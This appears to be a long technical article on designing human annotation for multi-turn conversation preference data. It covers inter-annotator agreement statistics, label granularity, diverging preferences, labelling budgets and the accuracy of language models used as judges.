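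Percent agreement can even rank the sub-dimensions wrongly. GPT-4.1 scored much higher on visual quality than on turn-level image-text consistency by percent agreement, but lower by correlation. Someone choosing which sub-dimensions to have a model label would make opposite decisions depending on the measure.

Correlation, in turn, doesn't measure whether a model's scores are consistently too low or too high. A model that always scores one point below the human annotators has a correlation of 1 with them but never matches their scores. In a milder case, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched only 8.9% of the human scores for conversation-level image-text consistency, but its correlation of 0.25 was its highest on any conversation-level sub-dimension.

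A low correlation between human and model scores may also be partly due to inconsistent human scores. If two people's scores for contextual coherence had a correlation of only 0.4, a model's correlation of 0.24 would be a less poor result. Chen and colleagues don't report the correlation between people, so readers can't make this comparison. The most informative thing to publish is a table of how often each human score occurred with each model score, because readers can calculate any measure of agreement from it.

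### Whether finer labels lower agreement

Annotators can give more detailed labels by judging smaller pieces of text, scoring more sub-dimensions, or using a scale with more points. Each of these could plausibly lower agreement by giving annotators more opportunities to differ, but the evidence is different for each.

#### Smaller pieces of text

The best comparison comes from a medical study, *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with three answers, one from doctors, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians, in two groups of three, rated the 300 answers in two ways. In the whole-answer version, they read an answer and rated how far they agreed that it was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. In the sentence version, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer on the same three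 dimensions, with each sentence highlighted in the full answer. The researchers alternated blocks of the two tasks to limit order effects.

The table shows agreement between the physicians, measured by Randolph's kappa. This version of kappa corrects for the agreement expected if annotators chose labels at random, with every label equally likely.

| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
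|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Each row has two sentence-level figures because the researchers measured agreement on the same ratings in two ways. For one, they compared the ratings of individual sentences. For the other, they first converted each physician's sentence ratings into a yes or no for the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence did so.

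Smaller units raised agreement on correctness and sharply lowered it on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest the difference depends on where the evidence is. A physician can check a sentence such as "Take this medicine with food" against medical knowledge without reading the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on the question and on what the other sentences already cover. Risks are difficult to judge in either version because the physician has to decide what the answer should have mentioned but didn't.

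Randolph's kappa probably overstates agreement on correctness because it ignores how common each label is. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, it is 0.80 for both sets of replies. Nearly all the sentences in the medical answers were correct, with average scores from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. Part of the rise from 0.74 to about 0.90 may therefore reflect how rarely a physician had reason to mark a sentence as wrong, but the fall in relevance is harder to explain this way.

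Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is right, since annotators can share a bias. When the physicians rated whole answers, those written by doctors scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. Rated sentence by sentence, the doctors' answers scored highest, at 0.99. The doctors' answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians reading a whole answer mistook length and detail for correctness, and that rating one sentence at a time made this less likely. If so, the whole-answer ratings were consistent partly because the physicians made the same mistake.

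The physicians took an average of 460 seconds to rate an answer's sentences, compared with 239 seconds to rate the whole answer. At their pay of $25 an hour, each physician's ratings cost about $3.19 and $1.66 per answer, respectively. They also found the sentence version harder, rating its ease at 2.56 out of 5 compared with 3.05, but were about equally confident in both. In a survey after the work, they described the sentence version as more mentally demanding but less frustrating.

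To find a faster method, Bologna and colleagues tested what would happen if the physicians had rated only three of the six sentences. The scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. With three sentences, the physicians' ratings also varied less than their whole-answer ratings for correctness and risks, and only slightly more for relevance. Rating three sentences would take about as long as rating a whole answer.

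The correlation is inflated because the three sentences are part of the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of all six. Sampling is also riskier for preference data than for comparing systems. If an answer has eight sentences and one of them is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it 62% of the time. Over hundreds of answers, sampling still gives a fair estimate of how often a system makes such mistakes, but a preference label has to be right for the particular answers in the pair.

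*LongEval* (Krishna et al., 2023), an earlier study of summaries, found that faithfulness scores varied less between annotators when they judged the small units of text within a summary than when they judged the summary as a whole. A summary is faithful if it is true to the text it summarises. The study used 120 summaries from the SQuALITY and PubMed collections, with three annotators for every unit.

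Part of that gain may come from averaging. If a summary's score is the average of nine unit judgements, and an annotator's errors on the nine are independent, the error in the average is a third as large as the error in a single judgement. This makes the score more reliable for comparing summaries. A more reliable score doesn't show that annotators agreed any better about individual units, which matters to anyone training a model on the unit labels.

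*LongEval* also tested partial annotation. Scores based on half the units had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 with scores based on all of them. Unrelated judgements would have given about 0.5, so this result supports sampling more strongly than the medical one. The summaries were probably more uniform in quality, so a few units would be a good guide to the rest.

Neither study used conversations, but the pattern fits the task of labelling them. A false statement or a contradiction usually has a definite location, so turn-level labels should help annotators agree on it. Omissions, such as the missing menu in the earlier dinner example, are more like relevance or risk communication, and annotators may agree less about them when the conversation is split into turns. InterMT's figures don't test this well, because none of its text sub-dimensions appears in identical form at both levels.

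#### More sub-dimensions

Annotators who score more sub-dimensions read the same text but judge each quality separately. Mehri and colleagues conjecture that people differ mainly in how much weight they give each quality. If so, agreement should be higher on the separate scores than on the overall score.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable and Crosslingual Method for Evaluating Second-Language Dialogues*, collected 10,908 conversations between learners of Chinese. Two native speakers scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on topic management, tone, opening and closing, and also gave an overall score. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for the four labels and 0.61 for the overall score.

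The direction of the gap supports the conjecture, but the gap is small and has other possible explanations. The overall score was meant to cover qualities that the four labels leave out, such as how responsive the speakers were. Annotators can also agree more easily on whether a conversation has an opening than on how good it is. And both annotators gave the separate scores as well as the overall one, which may have made their overall scores more alike.

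To test whether scoring sub-dimensions improves agreement, a dataset builder can have two groups of annotators label the same 200 conversations. One group gives only an overall score, and the other scores the sub-dimensions before giving an overall score. If the second group agrees better on the overall score, the sub-dimensions have helped annotators apply the same standard. The second group's scores would also show which sub-dimensions have low agreement, and those may need to be defined better or moved out of the main form.

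#### More points on the scale

Percent agreement tends to be lower on scales with more points, partly because annotators agree by chance less often. If they use every score equally often, they agree by chance 33% of the time on a three-point scale and 20% on a five-point scale. Percent agreement can therefore fall even if the annotators judge just as well, so comparing scales requires a chance-corrected measure.

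But small steps on a rating scale can also be hard to tell apart. Bologna and colleagues collected whole-answer ratings on a five-point scale and merged them into three categories before calculating agreement. They combined "agree" with "partially agree", and did the same with the two forms of disagreement. They explain that the finer distinctions had introduced variability without adding value. If one physician always chose "agree" where another chose "partially agree", their ratings would never match on five points but would always match on three.

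Merging suited their purpose of finding out whether answers were acceptable. It is less suitable for preference data, where both replies are often acceptable and the builder wants to know which is better. The difference between "agree" and "partially agree" may then be the only information in the scores. Collecting the finer scale and merging it later is safer, because distinctions that annotators never recorded can't be recovered. Weighted kappa or an alpha for ordered scales will show whether the extra points cause serious disagreements or only one-step differences.

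### Figures from other dialogue studies

Published agreement figures for turns and conversations vary widely, mostly because the annotation tasks differ. Ghazarian and colleagues published ConTurE, a set of 119 typed dialogues between people and chatbots. Three crowdworkers rated each chatbot reply as disliked, somewhat liked or liked, following instructions to consider how relevant and interesting it was. Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was only 0.31.

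At the other extreme, *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 for whole conversations. A language model wrote these conversations, in which a user asks for a text such as an email or a tweet and then requests changes to it over six turns. Three annotators rated 175 of them from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including fluency, coherence across turns and whether the replies followed the instructions.

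Alpha was far higher for the conversation-level labels in *CONVODRIFT* than for the turn-level labels in ConTurE, but this difference can't be attributed to the level of the labels, because the tasks and conversations also differed. The ConTurE workers rated how much they liked a reply, and had to combine relevance and interest in one score. The *CONVODRIFT* annotators had separate criteria, and several of these were close to checking a fact, such as whether a label for a change of tone was accurate. The *CONVODRIFT* conversations were also short and followed a fixed pattern.

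Comparisons within one study are more useful because the annotators and conversations stay the same. In *Interaction Matters*, Gao, Roever and Lau (2024) built an English dataset, SLEDE, from 120 half-hour conversations between Chinese speakers of English. In both SLEDE and the Chinese dataset, CNIMA, annotators marked small features of the language, such as a listener's "hmm", and scored each whole dialogue on the same four qualities.

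| Dataset | What annotators labelled | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| ConTurE | Single replies, liked or disliked | 0.31 |
| SLEDE | Features of words and short phrases | 0.63 |
| SLEDE | Features of whole utterances | 0.64 |
| SLEDE | Whole dialogues, four qualities | 0.65 |
| CNIMA | Small language features of both kinds | 0.66 |
| CNIMA | Whole dialogues, four qualities | 0.67 |
| CNIMA | Whole dialogues, overall score | 0.61 |
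| *CONVODRIFT* | Whole conversations, seven criteria | 0.76–0.96 |

Within SLEDE and CNIMA, agreement on fine labels and on whole dialogues is almost the same. This suggests that whole dialogues need not be harder to agree on, even when they last half an hour. However, the fine labels mark grammatical and conversational features rather than quality, and the researchers checked whether both annotators had marked each feature on the same words. The agreement figure therefore reflects how well people can spot these features, and agreement on whether a reply is helpful could differ. The speakers were also two people practising a language, and the tone score measured how informal they were.

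These word-level labels also show why chance correction is needed. Most words in a conversation are not part of any given feature. If two annotators each mark 2% of the words and never mark the same one, they still agree on the 96% that both leave unmarked. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be slightly below zero.

Published figures are a poor guide to how much agreement to expect on a new dataset. A pilot with the builder's own guidelines and conversations is a better one. *CONVODRIFT* shows a practical way to organize the main collection. All three annotators rated the same 175 conversations, which were used to calculate agreement. They then divided another 675 conversations between them, with two people rating each of 300 and one person rating each of the other 375. The shared conversations should be a random sample of the whole dataset, because agreement on a few easy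 conversations is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Agreement statistics count every disagreement between annotators as a problem, but people can understand two replies well and prefer different ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens, using the individual labels behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. HelpSteer2 has roughly 12,000 pairs, and the researchers took the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness scores as that annotator's preference.

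Agreement was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 respectively. The HelpSteer2 figure covers all pairs, including the high-disagreement pairs that the published dataset leaves out, so agreement should be higher in the published version.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of replies as *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other. Those cases are hard to explain by inattention to small differences.

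The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | What the annotators may have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
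| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem, story or phrasing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task that may be beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
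| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both are reasonable, and which is better depends on how much the user wants to read. More training could make annotators choose the same reply, but only by teaching them to follow the dataset builder's preference.

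Some disagreements come from errors, such as when an annotator prefers a reply because she missed a false statement in it. These disagreements have a right answer, which more time or a better-qualified annotator could produce. Errors played a part in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures suggest that most disagreement is not noise, but that treating all of it as taste would preserve a fair number of mistakes.

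The percentages are interpretations, however. Three of the researchers labelled the causes of 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A visible difference between two replies also may not be the reason annotators disagree, since replies often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one. To show that length divides annotators, one would need to check whether large differences in length are more common among diverging pairs than among pairs on which annotators agree.

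Agreement also depends on the choice of prompts. Disagreements over safety and two kinds of refusal were common in the MultiPref sample but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. A dataset with many risky requests will have lower agreement than one without them, even if the annotators are equally good.

Guidelines can prevent some of these disagreements. For example, they can tell annotators to prefer the shorter reply when both contain what the user needs, as HelpSteer2-Preference did for ties. This makes sense if the developer has already decided how the model should behave, but if the aim is to learn what users like, the rule removes the information the developer wants to collect. Labeling sub-dimensions is a compromise, because annotators can agree that a reply is long and accurate even when their overall preferences differ.

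Builders can distinguish missed faults from differences in taste by showing annotators each other's written reasons and asking them to judge the pair again, with no pressure to change their minds. Annotators will usually change their labels if they learn that a train in the reply doesn't exist, but not if they learn that a colleague likes bullet points. Builders should store both rounds of labels, because the first measures how well people notice faults unaided and the second gives a better idea of which differences are matters of taste.

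If a dataset publishes only the majority label, a pair of replies on which four annotators agreed looks the same as one on which they split three to one. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one reply about as strongly when annotators diverged as when they agreed, and that training on every individual label didn't solve this. They had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. It was better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Nobody can train or test such a model with only majority votes, so dataset builders should publish the individual labels, with an anonymous code for each annotator.

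## Fitting the labels to a budget

Every extra annotator, turn label or sub-dimension uses time that could have gone into labelling new conversations. Suppose a dataset builder can pay for 1,000 hours of annotators' time and wants preferences between pairs of six-turn conversations. Under InterMT's scheme, an annotator who labels one pair in full makes 65 judgements:

| Type of label | Calculation | Judgements |
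|---|---|---|
| Turn scores | 2 conversations × 6 turns × 4 sub-dimensions | 48 |
| Conversation scores | 2 conversations × 5 sub-dimensions | 10 |
| Turn preferences | 1 for each of 6 turns | 6 |
| Conversation preference | 1 for the pair | 1 |

If reading both conversations takes 240 seconds and each detailed judgement takes 10, a fully labelled pair with 65 judgements takes 240 + 65 × 10 = 890 seconds. If the annotator only chooses the better conversation, and that one judgement takes 15 seconds, the pair takes 240 + 15 = 255 seconds. The wages below are based on $9.40 an hour, the middle of the range that InterMT's annotators earned.

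| Labels on each pair | Seconds | Pairs in 1,000 hours | Wages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, one annotator | 255 | 14,100 | $0.67 |
| One verdict, three annotators | 765 | 4,700 | $2.00 |
| Full detail, one annotator | 890 | 4,000 | $2.32 |
| Full detail, three annotators | 2,670 | 1,350 | $6.97 |

Labelling conversations in full detail takes 65 times as many judgements as giving only overall verdicts, but only 3.5 times as long, because the annotator reads the conversations once either way. Even so, getting overall verdicts from three annotators costs less than getting full detail from one.

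The assumed 10 seconds per extra rating may be too low, since each one took about 15 seconds in the medical study *CQA-EVAL*. At that speed, 1,000 hours would produce about 3,000 fully labelled pairs instead of 4,000. The assumed 255 seconds and $0.67 for a single verdict look more realistic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference pairs for training reward models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Both assumptions are near the top of these ranges, which is plausible for pairs of whole conversations. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a similar team would need five to seven weeks for 14,100 verdicts.

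Reading time is the assumption most likely to be wrong. At 240 words a minute, annotators can read 960 words in 240 seconds, or 80 per turn including the user's message, and many chatbots write much more than that. With 300 words per turn, reading a pair would take 15 minutes, and 1,000 hours would be enough for about 3,900 pairs with one verdict or 2,300 with full detail. Full detail would then take only 1.7 times as long as a verdict, because annotators spend most of their time reading when conversations are long.

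### How large the existing datasets are

InterMT has about 52,600 conversations but only 32,459 sets of human annotations. Chen and colleagues call these sets "preference pairs" in their abstract and "sets of multi-dimensional human preference annotations" in the main text. These could mean different amounts of data, because one pair of six-turn conversations can yield seven preferences. If every set fully labeled one such pair, the work would have taken about 8,000 hours under the assumptions above, or less than seven weeks for InterMT's 30 full-time workers. Anyone who needs a certain number of conversation-level preferences will need to count them in the published files.

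Most other datasets with human labels cover only one of the two levels. For example, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) presents Voice Arena Goal, a dataset with labels for whole conversations. It has 200 spoken conversations in which a caller books or changes a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Raters compared conversations about the same task and chose which agent did the job better and which sounded more human.

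| Dataset | Amount of human-labelled data | Level | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterMT | 32,459 sets of annotations | Turn and conversation | 4 for turns, 5 for conversations |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 replies | Turn | 5 |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs of replies | Turn | 3 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | Turn, with written comments on the conversation | None for most turns |
| *CONVODRIFT* | 850 conversations | Conversation | 7 |
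| MTDEval test set | 600 conversations | Conversation | 10 |
| Voice Arena Goal | 397 pairs of conversations | Conversation | 2 |

Apart from InterMT, the datasets that score whole conversations have hundreds of items, while HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have 10,000 or more. Part of this gap is due to the time it takes to read a whole conversation.

The number of items doesn't show how much labelling went into a dataset. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the subject labelled every pair in MultiPref. Each gave an overall preference and a preference on each of three sub-dimensions, for a total of about 160,000 judgements. The dataset also records whether each preference was slight or clear and how long the annotator took. Recording the time costs nothing and would let a builder replace the guesses in the budget with measurements.

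Some of the money will go on pairs that get no usable label. In Voice Arena Goal, a majority of raters agreed on which agent did the job better in 260 of the 397 pairs. If a third of the builder's 4,000 fully labelled pairs also had no winner, about 2,700 would be left for training.

### Repeated labels or new pairs

Developers often collect only one label per pair. *ResponseRank*, for example, keeps one of MultiPref's four labels at random to imitate typical training data. Suppose each annotator picks the better conversation 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, because the probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. In the same labelling time, developers could label three pairs once each, with 70% of the labels right.

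#### For training

With 300 verdicts to spend, the choice is between 300 pairs with one label and 100 pairs with three:

| | 300 pairs, one label each | 100 pairs, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 210 | 78 |
| Wrong labels | 90 | 22 |
| Right minus wrong | 120 | 57 |
| Typical chance variation in that difference | 16 | 8 |
| Difference divided by chance variation | 7.6 | 6.9 |

The smaller set is cleaner, but the larger one gives slightly stronger evidence about any pattern that appears in all the pairs, such as annotators' dislike of contradictions. It also covers more topics and more kinds of fault.

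This comparison assumes that new pairs are free. By the same calculation, repeated labels are a better use of the budget once preparing a pair costs more than about a third as much as one label, or roughly $0.22 here. Model-written conversations often cost less than that. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used small open models to produce short conversations for one to two cents per pair, including labels from another model. Conversations with paid human users cost much more than $0.22, so it makes sense to label them several times.

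Repeated labeling also helps less when annotators find the same pairs difficult. If each annotator is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% on the rest, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of three is then right 97.2% of the time on the easy pairs and 50% on the hard ones, for an average of 73.6%. It would be right 78.4% of the time if each annotator were 70% accurate on every pair.

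A builder who wants majority labels can save money by asking for a third verdict only when the first two differ. The majority label is the same as it would be with three verdicts on every pair. If annotators are independent and right 70% of the time, the first two differ on 42% of pairs, so each pair needs an average of 2.42 verdicts instead of 3.

#### For evaluation

In a test set, wrong labels lower every score. A perfect judge would agree with only 70% of single labels but with 78.4% of majority labels. Repeated labels therefore show more accurately how good a judge is, and they make individual mistakes more worth inspecting. They have little advantage for finding out which of two judges or chatbots is better, because labeling more test items instead also reduces the effect of luck.

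Evaluation studies differ on whether a fixed number of ratings should cover more items or give each item more ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines how often a repeated study would rank the same systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which simulated comparisons of two models using seven real datasets, concludes that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items.

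The two studies probably conflict because they measure different things. When the aim is to rank systems, noise in individual ratings averages out over many documents. In the comparisons with up to 100 ratings per item, the spread of people's responses is part of the result, and a few ratings per item are not enough to estimate it.

Raters' individual habits can further raise the number of raters needed per item. If one rater is unusually harsh, adding other raters reduces her effect on the average, but giving her more items doesn't. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxicity ratings. A builder can reduce the influence of any one rater's habits by dividing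 the same number of labels among more raters.

The closest evidence from dialogue concerns emotion labels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tests how well a few labels predict the votes of a whole panel of annotators. On three collections of conversations, the second additional label improved the predictions about a third as much as the first. When the researchers simulated 15 budgets, spreading the labels over more items saved money in all 15, with statistically significant savings in 14. They caution that this isn't a rule for every project, and judging which conversation is better may be harder than naming an emotion.

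One label is a sensible default for most pairs in the training data. Three or more labels per pair are worth the money in a test set, and a project that studies disagreement needs many more.

### Cheaper ways to collect detail

A builder who can't afford 65 judgements for every pair can leave some out. But the annotator still has to read both conversations, so leaving out half the judgements saves much less than half the time.

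| Design | Judgements per pair | Pairs in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation scores and preference only | 11 | 10,300 |
| The same, plus full labels for two of the six turns | 29 | 6,800 |
| One turn-level and one conversation-level sub-dimension, plus the conversation preference | 15 | 9,200 |
| Full detail on a fifth of the pairs, one verdict on the rest | 65 or 1 | 9,400 |

#### Scoring some of the turns

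A random sample of turns, like a random sample of sentences, is better for estimating a model's average quality than for explaining a particular preference. If one turn in a six-turn conversation contains the decisive mistake, a random sample of two turns will miss it two-thirds of the time.

Annotators could instead read the whole conversation and then choose which turns to score, but they would pick the most striking ones. Their scores would make the model look more erratic than it is, so the builder shouldn't use them to estimate average quality.

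Another way to save time is to shorten the history that the annotator reads. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four annotators recorded what users wanted, such as a price limit or a colour. They read either the whole conversation or a summary of the user's earlier wishes followed by the latest turn. With the summary, the average time for 288 items fell from 4.08 to 2.92 hours, and the share of completely correct answers rose from about 73% to 84%.

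Judging a reply is a different task because the annotator doesn't know which earlier detail will matter. If the summary omits the user's nut allergy, an almond tart looks like a good suggestion. Annotators also need the original messages to see faults such as repetition.

#### Giving each sub-dimension its own pairs

If annotators score each pair on one turn-level and one conversation-level sub-dimension, the builder collects 9,200 conversation preferences instead of 4,000. But only about 2,300 pairs have scores for any given turn-level sub-dimension, and about 1,850 for any given conversation-level one. Full detail provides every score for all 4,000 pairs. Splitting up the sub-dimensions produces fewer scores on each because annotators spend too much of their time reading.

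The split can still be worthwhile if halo effects are a concern, since nobody scores two turn-level qualities of the same conversation. A builder can also estimate the missing labels. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of replies, with each pair labeled for preference on only one sub-dimension. They trained a small reward model for each sub-dimension, used it to estimate preferences on the other pairs, and kept the pairs on which the sub-dimensions conflicted least. Training on the selected 30% of the data gave better results than training on all of it.

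This supports estimating missing labels as a way to select data. It doesn't show that the estimates are as good as human scores, and one of the two main datasets was UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4. A reward model's errors can also carry over into the labels it estimates. For example, a model biased toward long replies will favour them in every pair it labels, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct for this.

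#### Detail on part of the data

The last design in the table gives about 1,900 pairs full detail and 7,500 a single verdict. It suits a builder who wants sub-dimension scores mainly to diagnose a model's problems, which doesn't require them on every pair. The pairs with full detail should be a random sample. If annotators give detail only on the conversations they find interesting, the scores will be a poor guide to the rest.

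### Using models as judges

Model judges are much cheaper than people, but their first results on InterMT were poor. Chen and colleagues asked models to score replies and conversations, and to choose the better one in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows averages over the sub-dimensions at each level, for models that gave no written reasons.

| Judge | Score correlation, turn | Score correlation, conversation | Pairs right, turn | Pairs right, conversation |
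|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.15 | 50.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.19 | 0.18 | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| Claude, with thinking | 0.21 | 0.14 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| o4-mini | 0.21 | 0.12 | 53.7% | 51.7% |

Written reasons made little difference to the pair results. The averages with and without reasons ranged from 50.3% to 53.9% for turns and from 50.9% to 54.9% for conversations.

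Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models judge single turns more accurately than whole conversations holds only for the scores, where the turn-level correlation was higher in all 12 tests. For the pairs, turn-level accuracy was higher in five of ten tests, and the two levels averaged almost the same.

Errors in the human labels may have lowered these figures. If the labels were right 70% of the time, a judge that matched 53% of them would be right about 57% of the time, which would still be too low to replace an annotator. The researchers advised against replacing annotators with judges, but all of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

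#### Newer judges on text

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 more recent models as judges on pairs of conversations about documents. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair and put a single fault into one turn of one of them, such as the assistant contradicting itself, forgetting an earlier instruction or inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the faulty turn and named the right one of seven kinds of fault, so it was unlikely to get credit by guessing.

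The reported Elo ratings, which come from the Bradley-Terry model and are best known from chess, ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 second at 1867. Gemini's 92-point lead means that on a pair where GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of giving the full correct answer, Gemini has about a 63% chance. On a pair that Gemini gets right 99% of the time, gpt-oss-20b would have about a 9% chance.

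Newer judges therefore differ widely, and their average would be of little use to a builder. Price is also a poor guide to quality. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, reached 1695 at $0.0023 per pair. Gemini costs more than ten times as much, and a human verdict, at $0.67, costs about 290 times as much.

The ratings don't measure how often a judge agrees with people about ordinary conversations. Each pair has a deliberately inserted fault, while real conversations can have several faults or none that everyone recognises. The researchers generated 1,200 pairs and kept 652 after automatic checks and the removal of pairs that were uninformative, problematic or probably mislabelled. They also checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with unclear or wrong labels.

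GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. A dataset builder should therefore avoid using the same model to write conversations and to judge them.

Human annotators could also use RankJudge's three-part answer as a short form, choosing the better conversation, marking the turn that decided it and naming the fault. At 275 seconds per pair, 1,000 hours would cover about 13,100 pairs, only 1,000 fewer than if annotators just chose the better conversation. The marked turn gives some evidence of where a conversation went wrong, but annotators would need an option for faults that don't belong to any one turn.

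#### Newer judges on speech

The results for Voice Arena Goal are much less encouraging. Depending on the model and its input, judges agreed with the human majority on 38% to 65% of pairs about task success and 38% to 67% about sounding human. Human raters agreed with the majority of the others on 84% and 87%, respectively. Always choosing the shorter conversation matched the human majority on 65% and 60%, so most judges did no better than that rule.

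These figures probably don't apply to the strongest judges in RankJudge, because Züfle and colleagues tested only open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Some of those models judged transcripts, which leave out most of what makes a voice sound human. Still, the results suggest that a builder shouldn't assume a small, cheap judge is adequate.

The researchers also tested judges on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, against the speakers' own views of how successful each conversation was. When a pair contained one of the most successful conversations and one of the least successful, judges that scored each conversation separately got up to 94% of pairs right. On more typical pairs, the best result was 66%. When comparing two conversations directly, two of the models chose the one they saw first about 90% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias,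 and a builder can discard verdicts that change with the order.

Züfle and colleagues also propose a way to put different judges' scores on the same scale. People first rate 32 conversations, and each judge scores the same ones. The builder then shifts and rescales each judge's scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores. Suppose the human scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. An 8 from that judge is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, so it becomes 8.5.

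This calibration greatly reduced the differences between the judges' score distributions, even on the flight-booking conversations, which it hadn't used. But it can't change which of two conversations a judge scores higher, so a judge that picks the right conversation 55% of the time will still do so after calibration.

#### Letting people correct the model

People spend less time labeling if a model labels everything and they correct only the labels that are probably wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model pass flags likely mistakes. If the model is right 80% of the time, people would ideally need to correct only 20% of the labels. Because the second pass misses some mistakes, the paper recommends adding a buffer. A 10% buffer nearly eliminated the loss in later performance on four of six datasets.

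The method depends on a judge that is usually right and a check that detects its errors. If the judge gets 55% of pairs right, people would have to correct the other 45% even with a perfect check. A builder should measure the judge's accuracy on a few hundred human-labelled pairs before relying on the method.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work of selecting training data between people and models. The data grew to millions of pairs. Human work accounted for only a few percent of them, but the researchers credit it with most of the improvement. Adding 12 million pairs without quality control brought almost no gain. When people and models selected the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

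### Generating the pairs as well

Models can generate both the conversations and the preference label by deliberately making one conversation in each pair worse. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fill a gap in standard preference data. Widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply, so they give a reward model few examples of conversations that go wrong over several turns.

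The method takes the opening turns of an existing conversation and has Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the good version, the assistant answers each message normally. In the bad version, it answers a slightly altered request. If the user asks for a vegetarian starter, for example, the assistant might describe a vegetarian dessert, a reply that is fluent and on topic but not what the user wanted.

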